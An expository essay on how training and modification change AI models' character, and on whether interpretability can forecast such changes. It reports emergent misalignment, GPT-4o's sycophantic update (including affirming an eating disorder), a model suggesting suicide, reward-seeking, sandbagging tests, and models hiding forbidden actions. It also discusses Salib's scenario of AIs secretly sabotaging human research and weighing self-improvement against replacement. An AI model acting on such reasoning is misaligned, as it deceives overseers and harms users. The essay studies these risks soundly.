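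The format of the training data matters as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as replies to people seeking advice. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They also found that the damage was greatest on questions that the original model represented similarly to the training data. Across six models and several sets of training data, the correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the malice of the answers averaged −0.73.

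The evidence on repair is mixed. Wang and colleagues cut the rate of malicious answers to 0.1% by training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although the model then remained more likely to write insecure code, and some other bad behaviours had not fully disappeared after 180 training steps. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery in an open model they had trained on risky financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair it and protect it against a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. Wang and colleagues used a different model and different data, so this result does not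 refute theirs, but it shows how easily the effect of a superficial feature of the data can be mistaken for a repair.

These experiments establish that a change can spread far beyond its purpose. They are weaker evidence about enlarging a memory, because the spread came from training on bad answers. Extending a context window by training on ordinary books is closer to what the harmless control groups received. Still, good data doesn't guarantee a safe change. Wang and colleagues also studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained for internal use to answer every request. The model had developed a tendency, unknown to anyone, to suggest suicide to vulnerable users, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made that tendency stronger.

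OpenAI has since studied whether the spread can also be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ask whether rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations improves behaviour in situations the training didn't include.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The insecure-code experiments used deliberately bad data, but in April 2025 OpenAI caused an unwanted change of character while trying to improve its product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating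 hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

The update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, stored memories of the user and more recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a new reward in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

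A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to it. Flattery still lowers the model's score by 0.6 points with any one change, and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, it raises the score by 0.2, so training begins to encourage flattery. Testing each change separately would find nothing wrong. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten changes can be combined in 1,013 ways, counting only combinations of two or more.

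The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

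The trial with users was unlikely to expose the problem because people often like flattery. The trial measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users would also do well in it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

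The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and decided that personality problems could block a release even when other measurements looked good.

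OpenAI's remark about stored memory is relevant to larger memories in general. It wrote that users' stored memories made the model's sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. A model that tends to agree with its users can do so on more subjects if it remembers their opinions. On this account, memory added to a fault that came mostly from training.

### The case for trial and error

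People often change things successfully without understanding them. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still debate exactly how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Medieval masons built cathedrals though they couldn't calculate the stresses in them. Waiting for a full explanation would have had serious consequences, including generations of operations on conscious patients.

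A trained model is also much easier to experiment on than a patient. Engineers can copy it, change the copy, test both versions on the same million questions, and delete the copy if it does worse. They can keep the old weights indefinitely and restore them within hours.

A company can also release a change to a few users first. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and an update has a fault that harms one in 10,000. Every affected user complains, and the company needs 20 complaints to recognise the fault and three more days to withdraw the update. If everyone has the update, the complaints arrive within five hours and another 300 conversations go wrong before the withdrawal, for a total of 320. If only 1% of users have it, the complaints take 20 days to arrive, but only three more conversations go wrong, for a total of 23.

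This works only if the people affected recognise the fault and report it. Users in the trial of the GPT-4o update gave favourable signals instead. A larger trial would have produced more of those signals, and a longer one might have helped only if some users grew tired of the flattery or came to regret its results.

Failures that appear late are a serious problem in medicine. From the 1940s doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, and researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. No short trial could have found this link. Engineers are better placed because they can test a model on very long texts before release, provided they think of the right kind of text. But restoring the model's old weights doesn't take back advice that someone has followed, or remove flawed code that is already running elsewhere.

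A slow shift can pass every test if engineers compare each version only with the one before. Suppose a model flatters its users in 10% of conversations, each update adds one percentage point, and the tests can't reliably detect a difference that small. After 20 updates, the rate is 30%. Comparing the latest version with a stored copy of the first would reveal the shift. But many companies use AI models to grade the answers, and if the grading model has drifted in the same direction, it may rate both versions as equally good.

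Small changes to a model can also have large effects, or effects that tests miss. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Their tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. With smaller shares of bad data, the tests could still show 0% misalignment even though internal measurements had begun to change. A developer whose data slowly got worse might therefore see nothing in the tests until the model was close to misbehaving.

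Trial and error therefore works well when faults are easy to recognise and their effects can be reversed. A loss of accuracy usually meets both conditions. A change of character is often hard to recognise, and a model that acts without supervision can have effects that cannot be reversed.

### Improving an emulated brain

Some researchers hope to make an emulation, or upload, which is a working copy of a person's brain on a computer. They disagree about whether anyone could make or improve one without understanding how the brain works.

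In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubted that a brain could be uploaded by measuring how each neuron responds to its inputs, mapping the connections and simulating the whole. He quotes Robin Hanson, who argues for this approach on the grounds that evolution made the brain's signal processing robust and kept it largely separate from everything else in the cell. In Hanson's view, engineers could therefore copy the signals and ignore the rest, as they already do in artificial ears.

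Byrnes answers with cases in which the rest matters. An animal learns to avoid a new food that makes it ill hours later, apparently because the first taste starts chemical changes in certain neurons that last three to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds could not make sense of the data. About thirty neurons control the movements of a lobster's stomach, and decades of work on their connections have not fully explained how. Byrnes argues that without knowing what a part is for, nobody can tell whether a simulation has left out something important.

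He nevertheless wishes such an emulation were possible, because he thinks it would be safe in one respect. It would be an unreadable block of data that mostly breaks if anyone alters it at random, so people could run many fast copies of a wise and kind person but couldn't turn that person into something else. Understanding the emulation would make careful changes safer, but it would also let people try reckless ones, such as giving it ten times as many neurons in the cortex or replacing all its drives with a wish to raise a company's share price.

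One commenter asked whether such an emulation would really break if a company bought it and tried to improve it blindly. Another suspected that it wouldn't, and gave this as one reason for being less worried about AI. Experience with trained networks partly supports the second commenter, since engineers can join copies of a model's layers and repair the damage with further training. But that requires the training method and plenty of text, and a simulation built neuron by neuron would come with neither. A third commenter described training an artificial network to reproduce the brain's behaviour instead. Engineers could retrain that kind of emulation, though it would be hard to prove that it was still the same mind.

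### An AI that modifies itself

If an AI changes itself, it faces the same uncertainty as its developers. The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would therefore have good reason not to change itself. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" metaphorically, to mean only that a capable system pursuing a goal would act as if it had such attitudes.

Salib argues that greater intelligence helps an AI achieve its goal only if the improved system still has that goal. People worry that a highly capable AI might pursue aims of its own at their expense, and a less capable AI has the same reason to worry about a more capable successor. The usual view, stated in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, is that an AI that can improve itself probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

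Salib gives two reasons why an AI might fail to pass on its goals even if it gave its successor exactly the same training objective. First, if the objective rewards each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor is a competitor for steel. Second, even if both share a single objective, training can instil a different goal that merely coincided with the objective during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys it could find. If a paper-clip machine has similarly learned to value bending metal, a successor that learns to cast metal will make more paper clips and still be a failure by the first machine's standards. To pass on the goals it actually has, an AI would first have to find them among its own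 weights, which is the problem human engineers face.

Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and making a successor share its goals. If it can pass on its goals before it can improve itself, it has no reason to wait. If it can improve itself before it recognises the risk, it may make some improvements before it stops. Salib thinks that recognising the risk comes first, then self-improvement, then the ability to pass on goals, because each seems to require most of what the previous one does, and more. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of AI, and nobody has learned to control an AI's goals reliably. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs are about as capable as people, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

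One objection is that many improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. An AI could run on faster processors, use better tools or make copies of itself that stop after finishing a task. Salib replies that copies may compete with one another, that building hardware would attract attention, and that a very large increase in speed might change what a mind cares about. These replies are weaker than his main argument. A pocket calculator doesn't change its owner's values, and a long series of equally modest additions, perhaps including a larger context window, could make an AI much more capable.

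Another objection is that doing nothing can be risky too. Let *s* be the chance that an AI achieves its goal if it stays as it is, *p* the chance that a successor shares the goal, and *g* the chance that such a successor achieves it. Ignoring any help from a successor with other goals, improvement is worthwhile if

p · g > s

With p = 0.5 and g = 0.9, the left side is 0.45. An AI with a 60% chance of success if left unchanged should decline the gamble. But if its developers are about to replace it and that chance is only 10%, it should accept. Salib himself points out that people stop running old models when better ones arrive, so an AI may often be in the second position.

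The AI may also not get to decide. Companies already use models to help develop the next ones, and competition pushes them to continue. Salib thinks a few advanced AIs might agree on a pause more easily than companies would, for example by showing one another their code, and might even slow human research by adding errors to it. That would be a strange way to achieve safety, since developers would be relying on systems that were deceiving them.

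Self-modification also weakens the best argument for trial and error. A stored copy protects against a bad change only if someone notices the change and is willing to reverse it. Engineers who modify a model keep their own goals, so they can judge the result by the standards they started with. An AI that has modified itself judges the result by whatever goals it now has, and if those have changed, it has reason to keep the new version and delete the old one. Someone unaffected by the change would have to hold the copy and decide whether to restore it.

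## What interpretability can predict about a modification

Engineers can undo a bad change to a model by restoring a stored copy, but only if somebody notices the damage. A good forecast of the damage would let them avoid the change or guard against its effects. Much of the research in mechanistic interpretability explains or repairs faults that other people have already found, rather than forecasting them.

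### What a forecast has to achieve

Someone who claims to predict a modification from a network's internals should state the expected effect before the change and check it afterwards. The forecast should also beat one made from behaviour alone, because otherwise looking inside has added nothing. A simple way to score this is

skill = 1 − (e / b)²

where *e* is the typical error of forecasts from the internals and *b* is the typical error of forecasts from behaviour. If behavioural tests predict the rate of flattery after fine-tuning to within about 10 percentage points, and internal measurements predict it to within 8, the skill is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. At zero or below, the engineers could have saved themselves the trouble of looking inside.

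Explaining a failure afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Suppose researchers have eight faulty models and eight sound ones, and search two million internal measurements for one that is higher in every faulty model than in any sound one. An irrelevant measurement has a 1 in 12,870 chance of passing this test. If all two million were irrelevant and independent, about 155 would still pass, and someone could use each to give a plausible explanation of the failure.

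Repair needs even less understanding, since engineers can restore the old weights without knowing what went wrong.

Few internal measurements on long texts meet the standard. The arithmetic of RoPE comes closest, because an engineer can calculate where the slow pairs will leave their trained range, while a model's errors on shorter texts do not reveal the coming failure. Liu measured attention mass on the evidence in the same run as the error it was supposed to predict, so the measurement is a diagnosis rather than a forecast. In the OlmPool models of Bertsch and colleagues, the strength of attention sinks predicted long-text scores no better than perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which can be measured without examining a model's internals.

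RoPE is also a special case because people designed it and know what each number in it is for, which isn't true of the parts of a network that make it polite or cautious. To forecast a change in character, researchers first need a way to measure character inside the model.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed such a measurement in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and used it to predict the effects of fine-tuning. They studied two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and focused mainly on malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts.

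The method starts from the name of a trait and a short description. Another AI writes five pairs of opposing instructions, such as one to flatter the user and one to be candid, and a set of questions that should bring out the difference. The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The researchers discard answers that didn't follow the instruction and average the activations over the rest. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

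v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

The Assistant Axis comes from the same kind of subtraction. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Researchers call this steering.

To forecast what a training set will do, Chen, Arditi and colleagues compare its answers with the answers the model would have given anyway. For each of the *N* questions, they compute the average activations for both answers and measure how far apart they lie along *v*, scaled to length one:

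ΔP = (1/N) · Σ (a_training − a_own) · v

If the training answers average 6 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 2, the difference, ΔP, is 4, and training will probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answers already average 6, training on the same data should have little effect on its sycophancy.

The team fine-tuned the models on 24 datasets. Some taught a trait openly, while others contained only mistakes in subjects such as medicine or mathematics. Datasets with a larger ΔP generally produced a stronger trait after training, so the measurement meets the first two parts of the standard. The researchers also measured how far training had moved the activations along each vector. This movement correlated closely with the strength of the matching trait (0.76 to 0.97), but it isn't a forecast because it can't be measured until training is finished.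 Vectors for other traits also had correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, partly because bad traits tend to grow together.

The obvious behavioural alternative to persona vectors is to have another model read the training data and rate how sycophantic it looks. The researchers tried something close to this on a large collection of real conversations. They used a model to remove answers that openly showed the trait, then fine-tuned on the remaining answers with the highest projections onto the persona vector, and the trait could still increase. Some of the answers the vector picked out, such as replies to requests for romantic role play, didn't look like sycophancy to a reader. This is the best evidence that persona vectors can detect something that reading the data misses, although the models were small and an AI judge scored the traits.

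The researchers also use the vectors to limit the change, by steering the model *towards* the bad trait during training. Suppose the training answers lie at 6 on the vector and the model at 2. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model is near 6. If the researchers add 4 to the activations throughout training, the model is already at 6, so training does little to move the weights in that direction. When the researchers stop adding the 4, the model returns to about 2. In the experiments, this limited the shift with little loss of general knowledge, whereas strong steering against the trait after training lowered test scores. The success of this preventive method makes the forecasts more credible, since it suggests that movement along the vector is part of how the data change the trait.

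### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

A forecast of this kind works only if the direction still represents the same trait after the model has changed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. In OLMo 3, directions for four traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Later training changed how strongly the model expressed each trait, mostly by suppressing it in a stage that teaches the model to prefer some answers to others, but the early directions remained largely effective for steering the finished chat model.

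A direction that lasts through all of that may well last through a context extension. But researchers who can steer a model along a direction can't necessarily forecast how far training will move the model along it. In the same experiments, different ways of eliciting a persona brought out different facets of it, so two teams could extract different vectors for malice and make different forecasts from the same data.

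A larger gap is that somebody has to name a trait before anyone can extract a vector for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five main dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and combined them by adding and subtracting. Such a set would cover a lot of ordinary character. It might still miss the change in the earlier example, where the model became too familiar after 40 exchanges, because the vectors would show that change only on texts long enough to trigger it.

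### Features behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI's researchers avoided naming the trait in advance when they studied why fine-tuning on wrong answers had made GPT-4o malicious in general. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions *d* are called features, and nearly all the amounts *f* are zero for any one token. Researchers have to infer a feature's meaning from the texts in which it is active.

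The researchers ran the same questions through the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked about two million features by how much their activity had risen. With that many features, some will separate good models from bad by chance, so they tested the top-ranked ones by steering with them. The most effective, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Several other features were related to sarcasm and satire.

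This is a strong explanation of the failure, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change. It is more limited as a forecast, because they found the feature by comparing the original model with models that were already misaligned. The feature could not have predicted the first case, but it might help predict later ones. In some mixtures of good and bad training data, its activity rose when only 5% of the answers were wrong, while the behavioural tests still found no misalignment.

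A toy example shows why an internal measurement can give earlier warning. Suppose the feature's activity rises by one unit for every five percentage points of bad data, and malicious answers begin at five units. Behavioural tests at 5%, 10% and 15% bad data all find no malicious answers, so extrapolating from them predicts none at higher percentages. The feature's activity at those percentages is 1, 2 and 3 units, and a line through those points reaches 5 at 25%. But the engineers have to know that malicious answers begin at five units, and they can learn this only from models that have already gone wrong. If the threshold differs from one kind of data to another, they can tell that something is changing but not when malicious answers will begin.

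Counting malicious answers can also miss small changes in behaviour. A more sensitive test is to compute the probability that the model would write a particular malicious answer, which requires only the model's outputs. That probability could rise from one in a billion to one in a million long before any such answer appeared in a test. A fair comparison would measure the toxic persona feature against this more sensitive kind of test.

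The team also reversed the misalignment, mostly without using the feature. An engineer could have supplied the 120 or so good examples without looking inside the model. The feature then served as one more check on whether the repair had worked.

Another result on the same problem comes closer to a forecast. Li and colleagues linked the damage on each question to how similarly the original model represented that question and the training data. An engineer can measure this similarity before training, and it indicates where damage would be worst if it occurred, but not whether it will occur.

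### Small trials

To predict what a change will do, engineers can also make a small version of it and extrapolate. They might fine-tune a copy on 1% of the data, or extend a partly trained model, as Bertsch and colleagues did. Their earliest trial used only 4% as much text as a main training run of 2 trillion tokens, yet it showed which of two designs was better. But the designs differed less at that point than at any later one, so a trial that early could miss a smaller difference. The team therefore trained its other models on 140 billion tokens before extending them.

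A trial needs no theory of what is happening inside the model, and because it runs the real model, it includes interactions that nobody has thought of. So when internal measurements and a trial disagree about the average score after a context extension, most engineers would be wise to trust the trial.

A trial reveals only what engineers measure, and it can miss faults that appear past a threshold. Testing an extended model at 100,000 and 200,000 tokens reveals little about a part that misfires at 700,000. A sample too small to contain any long conversations will not expose a fault that arises in them. In both cases, knowing the mechanism could help engineers decide where to look, as the RoPE arithmetic does.

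### Theories of training

Some researchers are trying to predict from the training process how a model's character will change. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that scores well, so a trait should spread if the attempts that show it earn more reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it in several reinforcement learning set-ups. They hope such measurements will give researchers a shared way to compare and test the qualitative arguments usually made on the subject. They also want to find which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

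The simplest textbook case gives an idea of what such a pressure looks like. It is not the framework's own formula. Let *p* be the share of attempts that show the trait, Δ the extra reward they earn on average, and η the learning rate. If a single adjustable number controls *p*, one training step changes it by about

η · p² · (1 − p)² · Δ

At p = 0.5, the factor in front of Δ is 0.0625η. At p = 0.01, it is more than 600 times smaller. A useful trait that starts out rare may therefore hardly spread, while a common one with the same advantage spreads quickly.

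*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives an example in which models had to open chests. A key usually worked, but when it failed, the best choice could be to switch to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the decisions in the text the models had learned from, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the reward gap between the original model and the best possible policy. When the switch was very rare in that text, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key and reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half.

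A developer could use a theory of training to forecast the direction of a change before training, by checking how often the model already shows a skill and how often it succeeds. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so theories of training are as much an alternative to interpretability as a support for it.

More worryingly, Van der Weij and colleagues also predict that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work on every kind of task. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever earns a high score instead of at the task itself. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a model practises on 10,000 problems, divided evenly into kinds. A trick specific to one kind gets practice from 1,000 problems if there are ten kinds, but from only ten problems if there are 1,000 kinds. The general habit of working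 out what the grader rewards gets practice from all 10,000 either way.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training lets it dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor. A developer could in principle measure both quantities and predict whether reward-seeking reasoning will dominate by the end of a planned run.

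The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader liked one thing and another authority, such as their users, liked something else. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 during a training course and found no such effect.

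One course project on a different model doesn't refute the original finding. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform for reward-seeking to spread. But that explains the result only after the fact, and someone with a good theory would have calculated beforehand whether reward-seeking would spread in Olmo. Until researchers publish such calculations for particular models and check them, the theory is a little too easy to fit to either outcome.

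### Training a model to predict experiments

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training one AI to predict the results of experiments on another, which he calls the subject model. His team at the research organisation Transluce plans to use a very large number of these experiments. Each is a short computer program that changes the subject model or its input, for example by fine-tuning or steering, and then measures the result. The overseeing model learns to predict some of the program's outputs from the others.

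Steinhardt's example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. The program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the subject model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A third model rates the skill of the answers from 0 to 10. If the answers to the unlabelled tasks score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports sandbagging. The overseeing model would have to predict whether the program will report sandbagging, or suggest a kind of task for which it would.

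The plan meets the first two parts of the forecasting standard by design, because anyone can run the program afterwards and check the prediction. Running programs also provides unlimited correct training data. It is not yet known whether the forecasts would beat simpler ones, because the project is at an early stage and its designers intend to scale it up step by step.

Even if the overseeing model works, it may not provide an understanding of the subject model's mechanisms. It would be a large network whose own reasoning nobody can fully read, and its forecasts would be reliable over the range of experiments it had trained on. A context window ten times longer than any in those experiments could lie outside that range for both the overseer and the subject model. The advantage of this approach is that a person can check any single forecast by experiment without trusting the overseer.

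### Interpretability in late 2026

The largest interpretability teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim to understand neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to support behaviour. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

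Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter for developing very capable AI safely, and began measuring their progress by experiment.

Anthropic shifted partly because the main behavioural alternative, reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer, may be getting weaker. Developers can often learn what a model is doing this way. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model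 was "thinking" at the time, which its text may not show.

Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. A translation might read that the model suspects it is being tested. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and there is no original text to check it against. Researchers also fit the tools to a particular version of a model, so someone has to check that they still work after the model is modified.

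Most of this work either uses monitors to detect unwanted behaviour as it happens or explains the behaviour afterwards by tracing its causes. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. This is forecasting in the strict sense, but the monitors already in use are no evidence that it will succeed.

### Is partial understanding enough?

The argument for relying on partial understanding is that engineers rarely need to predict every effect of a modification. Someone who wants to know whether a dataset will make a model more sycophantic needs only one good direction, not an understanding of the whole network. The engineers who repaired RoPE didn't know how the rest of the model worked, and most of their repairs succeeded. On this view, a complete account would help, but waiting for it would delay work that is already useful.

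The worry about modifying an unknown mind is mostly about effects that nobody has thought to ask about. In the earlier example of a change that alters 200 behaviours, the chance of at least one unseen harm was about 55%. If internal measurements reliably covered half of those behaviours, the chance would fall to about 33%. That reduction is well worth having, but it is far from a guarantee of safety, and nobody knows what share of a real model's behaviours the existing measurements cover.

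Some researchers think the teams gave up on a complete account too soon. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that networks mostly don't pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers had come to believe that they do, which is a main reason for using sparse autoencoders. In his audit of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. When he restricted layers to very few neurons, those neurons stayed interpretable. The sparse autoencoders he examined mostly found copies of existing neurons.

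If he is right, researchers could study the network's neurons directly, and understanding a whole network might be much more feasible than they had assumed. Africa calls this a working hypothesis and its most optimistic version highly speculative. Researchers would also need more than a catalogue of neurons. In the example of the model that mistakes long novels for lists, an engineer who knew only that one neuron counts names and another recognises lists could not predict the fault. The engineer would also need to know that the second neuron depends on the first and switches at a count of 40.

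Researchers could partly settle how much understanding is enough by holding a forecasting contest. Bertsch and colleagues have released 38 saved versions of each of their 26 models, from before and after the extension, and hope that others will use them to test new methods of prediction. The final scores are public, so a method tuned on these models would still need testing on new ones. Researchers could publish forecasts for a few new designs, some based on internal measurements and some on behaviour and small trials, then extend the models and compare the results with the forecasts. They could test predictions about character in the same way, by forecasting how a model's manner in very long conversations will change and then holding the conversations.
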